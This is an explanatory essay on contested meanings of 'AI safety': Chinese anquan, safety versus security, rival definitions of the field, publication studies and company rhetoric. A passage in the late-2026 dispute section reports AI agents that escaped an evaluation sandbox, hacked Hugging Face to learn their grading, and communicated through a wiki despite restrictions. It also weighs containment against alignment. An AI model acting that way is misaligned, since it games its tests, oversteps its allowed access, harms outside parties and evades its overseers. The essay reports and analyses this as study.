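The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese newspaper could translate the British institute's old and new names identically. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* have both meanings too.

In September 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published a document with the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It divides AI risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that arise from its use. The first group includes opaque models, bias, poisoned training data, stolen models and backdoors. It also includes the danger that other countries will restrict exports of chips and software to China.

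The risks of using AI include leaked secrets, cyberattacks, and help with biological and nuclear weapons. They also include content that threatens national security or social stability, feeds that show people only what they already believe, discrimination, disruption of jobs and education, and AI that one day escapes human control.

A second version, in September 2025, gave more attention to loss of control and openly downloadable models. It also separated out the wider effects of AI use on society and the environment.

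The Chinese list includes almost everything that British and American officials moved in or out of their institutes' remits. An *anquan* framework is so broad that the same rules can treat both a model that gives instructions for nerve gas and a model that criticizes the government as risks. Foreign readers who see "AI safety" in an English translation may mistakenly assume that it refers only to dangers like nerve gas.

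The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but Chinese officials can tell the two apart. Chinese engineers distinguish accidents from attacks as engineers elsewhere do, and add a word or two when the difference matters. The ambiguity causes more trouble between governments, because diplomats can agree to cooperate on AI *anquan* while one side is thinking of accidents and the other of state security.

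### Accidents and attackers

Specialists who distinguish safety from security usually do so by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. The paper defines security as the system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe on the road but easy to hack, and a medical system may be well protected against theft but unsafe because it is biased.

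They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may change the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from it. Suppose the message is 4, 1, 7 and the checksum is the last digit of the sum. Since $4+1+7=12$, Alice adds a 2. If noise turns the 7 into an 8, the sum becomes 13, so Bob expects a 3. He receives a 2 instead and can tell there was an error.

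The method fails against Eve, who changes the message on purpose. She turns the 7 into an 8 and the 2 into a 3, and Bob doesn't notice. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a secret key $k$. Alice sends $S=\mathrm{MAC}(m,k)$, a code that depends on both the message $m$ and the key, and Eve can't calculate the right code for a changed message without knowing $k$.

The same difference appears when engineers judge an AI system by its failure rate. Suppose a chatbot's safeguard fails on one prompt in 10,000, independently each time. A user who asks ten ordinary questions has about a 0.1% chance of meeting a failure. An attacker whose program tries 50,000 prompts will find at least one with probability

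$$1-0.9999^{50{,}000}\approx 99\%.$$

A failure rate low enough for honest users can therefore be too high against an attacker, who learns from each attempt and needs to succeed only once.

Lin and colleagues recognize that each kind of failure can cause the other. A hacker who takes over a car can make it crash, and a propagandist can exploit a predictable bias. The remedies can also conflict, because publishing how a model works helps people find its mistakes but may show attackers its weaknesses.

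These definitions don't fit the British institute's new name well. Under them, loss of control through a misaligned model is a safety problem, yet the AI Security Institute works on it. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack, that isn't a safety failure, because the person intends the harm. It is clearly a security failure only if the person first breaks the chatbot's safeguards, because otherwise the chatbot is the tool of the attack and not its target.

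The confusion arises because computer specialists use "security" to mean protecting an AI system from people who might tamper with it, while defence ministries use it to mean protecting the country from people who might use AI to do harm. Kyle mainly meant protecting the country. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code, and includes malicious use under "safety". By that definition, most of the AI Security Institute's work is safety research.

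### The dispute of late 2026

Events in 2026 made the distinction harder to apply. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Some other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others attacked a public collection of software.

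AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, because the agents had pursued a high score in ways their makers didn't want, and more capable agents may learn to hide such plans. Cybersecurity specialists mostly thought the company had neglected basic precautions, since the agents' goals would have mattered much less without a route to the internet.

Intention doesn't settle who is right. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so for OpenAI this was an accident, but Hugging Face's defenders faced a break-in and had to respond as they would to a human intruder. If a definition sorts harms by whether a malicious person caused them, it's unclear where an attack without such a person belongs. Leveson's approach handles the case more easily because it involves identifying missing controls rather than bad intentions.

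Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the security specialists about the cause. Known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. But they disagree that 30-year-old security methods are enough, because controlling increasingly capable agents requires new research. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

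The argument for control is strong for the incidents so far, in which the agents were poor at hiding what they had done. It is weaker for future agents that can find new flaws in the container. Containment and good goals also protect against each other's failures, so a developer would want both, and where it should spend more money next depends on how badly it has neglected each.

*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes a quarrel between the two fields, partly over who gets to decide whether AI is safe. In September Geoffrey Hinton and two others briefed US senators on the dangers AI poses to humanity. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that nobody had spoken for cybersecurity or for the people who investigate break-ins and clean up after them. Lee thinks the predictions of doom deserve investigation but wants more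 attention to systems already in use.

Casey Ellis, another security specialist, finds the division into camps unproductive. In *Dichotomies* (2026), Ellis sees AI as a tool, a target and a threat at once, and expects it to make the basics of security more urgent without replacing them. For the attack on Hugging Face, those basics would have included limiting what the agents could reach, monitoring them, and having somebody ready to stop them.

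## Proposals to widen or narrow the field of AI safety

The boundaries of AI safety affect which projects win grants, what students read and which experts governments consult. Cybersecurity specialists felt left out when Hinton briefed the senators, and people who study bias or surveillance have often complained of being left out too. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition that would include anyone who tries to reduce the harm AI does.

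### Three definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three "conceptions" of AI safety:

- On the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems.
- On the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field deals wholly or mainly with catastrophes that future AI systems might cause.
- On the *Engineering Conception*, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses methods such as hazard analysis.

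Some projects fit one conception and not another:

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard analysis of a hospital's triage assistant | Yes | No | Yes |
| A philosophical essay on whether intelligent machines would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| A proposal for a law against biased hiring software | Yes | No | No |
| A plan to use AI to give citizens a new way to take part in politics | No | No | No |

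The last project may be worthwhile, but it aims to do good rather than prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out much work on power and legitimacy, such as work on whether a company has any right to make a certain decision about people, even if its software makes that decision well.

They think most researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that these researchers often talk as if the Catastrophic Conception were true. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is "particularly concerned" with existential risk. Because they chose such examples by hand, they can show that people talk this way but not how many do.

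Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask how people should use the term "AI safety", rather than how they already use it. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does.

For the first purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates work that belongs together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. Most research on resisting attacks or interpreting a network's inner workings also uses present systems and applies to harms of any size. The Engineering Conception would exclude both Bostrom's arguments about what a superintelligence would want and proposals to license large training runs.

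The argument is stronger against the Catastrophic Conception than against the Engineering Conception. Leveson's system safety treats regulators as part of the system, so an engineer using her approach could analyse a licensing scheme, although Bostrom's arguments are still hard to fit into the Engineering Conception.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety research. The Safety Conception has a similar problem because it also sorts research by the researchers' aims. It counts a team that studies a network to prevent harm, but not a team that runs the same experiment out of curiosity. This matters less in practice, since nearly anyone can truthfully say that they would like AI to do less harm.

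### Would a broad field choose the best work?

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders choose projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The other two communities do the same, except that one considers only catastrophes and the other only engineering.

The first community is bound to come out ahead. Let $v(p)$ be the harm that a project $p$ would prevent, $A$ the set of all projects, and $C$ the projects about catastrophes. Since $C$ is a part of $A$,

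$$\max_{p\in A} v(p)\;\ge\;\max_{p\in C} v(p).$$

A funder who knows $v$ never gains by looking at fewer projects. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini include merit-based funding in their description of the first community, and don't show that a broad definition would bring it about. Funders in a broadly defined field can still give their money to whatever is fashionable or easy to measure.

Real funders also don't know $v$. Suppose a fund can afford only one of two projects. A test for bias in hiring software would prevent $20 million of harm, and records of past cases make that estimate fairly reliable. A study of how AI might escape control has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a loss of $1 trillion, so its expected value is $100 million and the fund should choose it. If the chance is instead one in 100,000, the expected value falls to $10 million and the fund should choose the bias test. Nobody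 can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so a committee comparing the two projects would either guess or prefer the one with better evidence.

One reason to have specialised fields is that experts can judge research in their field without ranking its importance against others. Heart specialists, for example, can usually tell a good heart study from a bad one without deciding whether heart disease matters more than cancer. A government or donor still has to weigh many considerations when dividing money between the two, and defining a field doesn't make that decision any easier.

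Harms that a narrow AI safety field leaves out would not necessarily go unstudied, because other researchers can work on them. Research on bias and fairness, for example, has its own conferences and a literature of thousands of papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's political argument is stronger. If a government invites only people who study catastrophes to an "AI safety" summit, experts on discrimination are left out, and having a good conference elsewhere doesn't make up for that. They also think the two groups can learn a lot from each other. For example, people who study deceptive AI could use research on misinformation. They recommend that companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and that funders support safety research that doesn't mention catastrophes, neither of which requires settling what "safety" means.

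They deny that their proposal would neglect catastrophes. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still be funded if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, which they suspect it doesn't. They published this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, an incident that made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. It also supports them in one respect, because a definition of AI safety limited to future systems would exclude this loss of control over existing ones.

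### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of safety has grown. They use the idea of "concept creep", psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated and deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. The word then expanded horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as harassment among office workers or online, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended unkind act.

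Fearnley and Habli find both horizontal and vertical creep in AI safety. They start from the traditional engineering harms to health, property and the environment. Horizontal creep added existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages a whole group. Vertical creep lowered the threshold for harm to health. Engineers had always counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but researchers now also propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on its users' mood.

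Proponents of a broader definition see two benefits. Analysts who consider more kinds of harm get a fuller picture of how risks combine. Developers have to be more explicit, because readers can no longer infer from the word "safe" which harms are meant. In a safety case for a chatbot, for example, developers now have to specify whether they cover lonely users who become dependent on the chatbot, or only users who ask for poison recipes.

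Defining AI safety broadly causes quarrels among researchers and gives the field too many tasks. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and help people who had lost their jobs. A vague definition also makes it easy for a company to present a general improvement as progress on safety, a practice that critics call "safetywashing". For example, a new model that knows more chemistry will make fewer dangerous mistakes when answering questions about cleaning products, but it may also be more useful to a poisoner.

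Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the expansion is good or bad overall. They ask researchers and officials to state which meaning they are using.

Whether existential risk or bias was the later addition to AI safety depends on where the history starts. Existential risk came late if the history starts with safety engineering. But when Hibbard wrote about "AI safety" in 2003, he was arguing about superintelligence, and questions of bias joined the subject later. People who came to the field through that debate could reasonably feel that the term was stretched to cover bias, rather than existential risk. Fearnley and Habli quote reports and papers that show the broad meanings exist, but they do not count how often people used each one.

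### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 and discarded those that weren't mainly about AI, didn't address making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use.

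They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, which can cause errors such as misreading a blurred image. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as an AI rewriting its own code or resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

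The review shows that a large body of ordinary engineering research fits under the name "AI safety", but it is weaker evidence about what people in the field care about. A search for "robust" will find papers on blurred images, and some of their writers may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also left out the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. A researcher may also study reward hacking out of fear of extinction without mentioning extinction in the paper.

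Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gave a very different picture in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) because they studied the AI safety community. They concluded that its members are generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. According to De, Lima and Zou's *What is Safety? Corporate Discourse, Power, and the Politics of Generative AI Safety* (2026), Ahmed's team examined the universities, funding, student groups and prize competitions that built the field. The team warned of a monoculture, in which the same institutions decide which problems matter, train newcomers and reward the results.

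Both accounts can be accurate, because a few well-funded organisations can dominate what politicians and newspapers understand by AI safety while thousands of engineers publish on technical problems such as blurred images. The papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed can't refute a claim about who has influence. Ahmed's team studied only one community, so their work can't show what most technical research is about.

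### Safety and ethics as two communities

Research on fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on disadvantaged groups is usually called "AI ethics". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate this field is from AI safety by looking at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They scored each author by the share of keywords in that person's papers that came from the safety list.

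Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The percentages reported for each community imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, about 49 would have been between the two.

However, the method exaggerates the gap. An ethics paper written by two people moves both their scores towards ethics, so co-authors tend to end up with the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes this effect, so the comparison can't correct for it. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, so the two communities overlap more than the headline figure suggests.

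Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link someone in safety to someone in ethics. Without the 100 best-connected authors, that figure drops to zero. But it also drops to zero in the random networks, and it starts at 53% in those with shuffled labels. Most of the apparent fragility therefore arises because a few people write a great many papers, as in most sciences.

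The share of people in one community who are linked to people in the other through co-authors is a better indication of the divide. Of all pairs with one person in each community, 16.9% are connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when the community labels are shuffled, so there is a gap, but not an enormous one.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. They used all 1,770 ethics papers published since 2018 at two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Their 1,780 safety papers included 383 from their earlier review and 1,397 others, mostly from 35 laboratories and research groups. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

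Almost only ethics papers discussed workplace surveillance, the environment, and people's ability to contest automated decisions, while AI that improves itself, collusion between AIs, and outsiders tampering with an AI's reward came up almost entirely in safety papers. Both groups were interested in seven broad problems, including unreliable tests, weak regulation, and models that nobody can explain, though often for different reasons. For example, a person refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again, while an engineer who suspects a model is deceptive wants to see how it works inside.

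The comparison depends on how they collected the papers. Fearnley and Habli presented their paper about safety at AIES, so this method would count it as ethics. Abstracts from the two groups have also become more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers have moved closer to the ethics ones. This could mean that the two communities' interests are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also be because researchers in both now write with the same AI tools.

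Roytburg and Miller describe four ways of dealing with the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to discuss the disagreement, attend the same conferences without engaging with each other's arguments, or work together on shared problems while admitting where they differ. Roytburg and Miller favour the last, and suggest a test that a model passes only if it both resists attacks on its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. The two fields could build such a test together without merging, just as doctors and engineers build a pacemaker. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas go further in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, calling the division into "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" a false binary because opinions about AI vary in many more ways than two.

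### Widening the field or finding a separate word

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson want a broad, sociotechnical field. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 letter in the journal *Science*, they observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Their central argument, which Fearnley and Habli quote, is that people with power have often used digital technology to pursue profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting "those values, too".

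A sociotechnical approach to AI safety would change what researchers study. When Dutch officials wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, a technical team could have reduced the number of errors. A sociotechnical team would also have asked how families could appeal and whether officials should have used an automated system at all.

One objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that engineers can't build "justice" into a program until somebody defines it, and people disagree about the definition. This difficulty is real, but it isn't unique to justice, because safety engineers already depend on other people's values when they decide which risks are acceptable. In Leveson's method, the people affected by a system list the losses they want to avoid, and that list could include unfair accusations as well as physical injuries.

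People who fear extinction object instead that a broad term draws attention away from the worst outcome, which has no victims yet who could campaign against it. If "AI safety" covers everything, a government can spend its whole safety budget on deepfakes, a company can advertise its work on rude chatbots, and both can truthfully claim to take safety seriously. This is why Yudkowsky wanted different names for preventing extinction and for making banks lend fairly, and why some researchers adopted "existential safety" after the meaning of "AI safety" had broadened.

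Both sides of this dispute can cite the 2025 review. Kasirzadeh takes the small number of papers on extinction to show that AI safety is a broad engineering field and that public debate has misrepresented it. A person worried about extinction could take the same number as evidence that the problem is badly neglected and that the broad label makes this harder to see.

Kasirzadeh accepts that talk of extinction attracts attention and money, but argues that it does damage when it crowds out other approaches or makes the public distrust the whole subject. On this view, practical successes with today's systems would make people more willing to fund work on distant dangers. That is plausible, but voters could also conclude from those successes that the problem is solved, and become less willing to fund such work.

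Many critics of the focus on extinction fear the opposite, that this focus draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Each side therefore suspects that a shared label would help the other. None of the literature and network studies tracks funding, so they can't show which side is right.

A separate word for existential risk seems sensible and doesn't require a separate field. Doctors have different words for a stroke and a sprain, though both belong to medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, but their reasons concern who works together and who gets consulted, which a more precise vocabulary needn't affect.

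A new word may not stay precise for long, though. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examined 281 language technology papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators read each title and abstract and noted what the researchers wanted the AI to be aligned with. The most common label was "underspecified", meaning the abstract didn't make this clear. Some of the full papers may have been clearer, but people can evidently use "alignment" too without saying what they mean.

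### Chen's objection to the word "safety"

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) describes safety as a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it is. This vagueness is useful to politicians. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) connected safety with independent audits and protection from discrimination, while the California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other, yet supporters of both could say they favoured AI safety.

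Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks such agreement has a drawback. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argues that talk of "safety" turns questions about power into questions about administration. AI is profitable partly because companies collect people's data and because workers have lost bargaining power. When the debate is about safety, activists can demand audits, reports and risk assessments, but they find it difficult to ask whether a company should collect the data at all.

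Suppose a warehouse uses AI to time its workers' every movement. An auditor can check that the software times people accurately and doesn't treat women worse than men. If it passes, the managers can call it safe. The workers may still object to being timed every second, or want a share of the money the system saves, but the audit doesn't address either concern.

Chen's evidence comes from the history of American policing. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, President Truman's administration promoted a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. It defined the danger as "lawless" violence, which implied that police violence was acceptable if officers followed the rules. Reformers then focused on better procedures and more professional police forces, and in Murakawa's account this helped fill America's prisons.

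A historical parallel can show that such a shift is possible, but not that AI policy will follow the same path. Laws about dangerous technology can go further than audits. The EU, for example, has banned some uses of AI. Much depends on whether people treat safety as the only question. Chen agrees that AI should be safe and values the people who work on privacy and bias, but wants those who care about present harms to resist uniting around safety.

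Widening the field as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest would not answer this objection. They would welcome research on surveillance and economic harm, but they mostly leave questions of power and legitimacy to other disciplines. Their definition covers how to prevent an outcome already assumed to be harmful, while the warehouse's managers and workers disagree about whether the timing is a harm at all. Chen and Yudkowsky, who have very little else in common, would both be better served if people stopped using "safety" for so many different concerns.

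### How companies use the word

De and colleagues studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched the companies' websites for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and analysed 25 documents from each company. They finished collecting the documents in July 2025.

The companies described safety as a duty they share with users, governments and the public. They went into detail about testing and monitoring, but were vague about who would be responsible for harm that had already happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies also stressed that nobody can foresee everything a model will do, and presented safety as a process of releasing products carefully and learning from what goes wrong. This is a reasonable approach to engineering, but it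 also gives a company a ready excuse if a product hurts someone.

De and colleagues interpret all this as a way of claiming authority: a company makes itself indispensable by defining safety as requiring constant access to the most advanced models. OpenAI wrote that policy work alone "would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what happened to society.

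The quotations support this interpretation, but it is also possible that the companies believe what they write and are right. De and colleagues also didn't compare AI companies with others. Carmakers and drug companies may be just as vague about blame on their websites, since few companies want to invite lawsuits.

They warn that researchers who adopt the companies' language may also adopt their priorities. They rely largely on Ahmed's team for the claim that this already happens. Their own analysis covers what companies write, not what researchers do with it. To measure the influence, someone would have to check whether researchers changed their subjects or definitions after a company published a framework or offered grants.

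Dönmez and Falenska's survey contains a hint of such influence. In 75 of the 281 papers, researchers treated alignment as satisfying people's recorded preferences, often under headings such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Anthropic's researchers had popularized those three aims in 2021, and the company later released a large public set of preference data. Dönmez and Falenska find that the available data shaped this kind of work. Researchers may have chosen the aims because they agreed with them, but using a company's definition of harmlessness is also much cheaper than paying thousands of people to judge answers by a new one.
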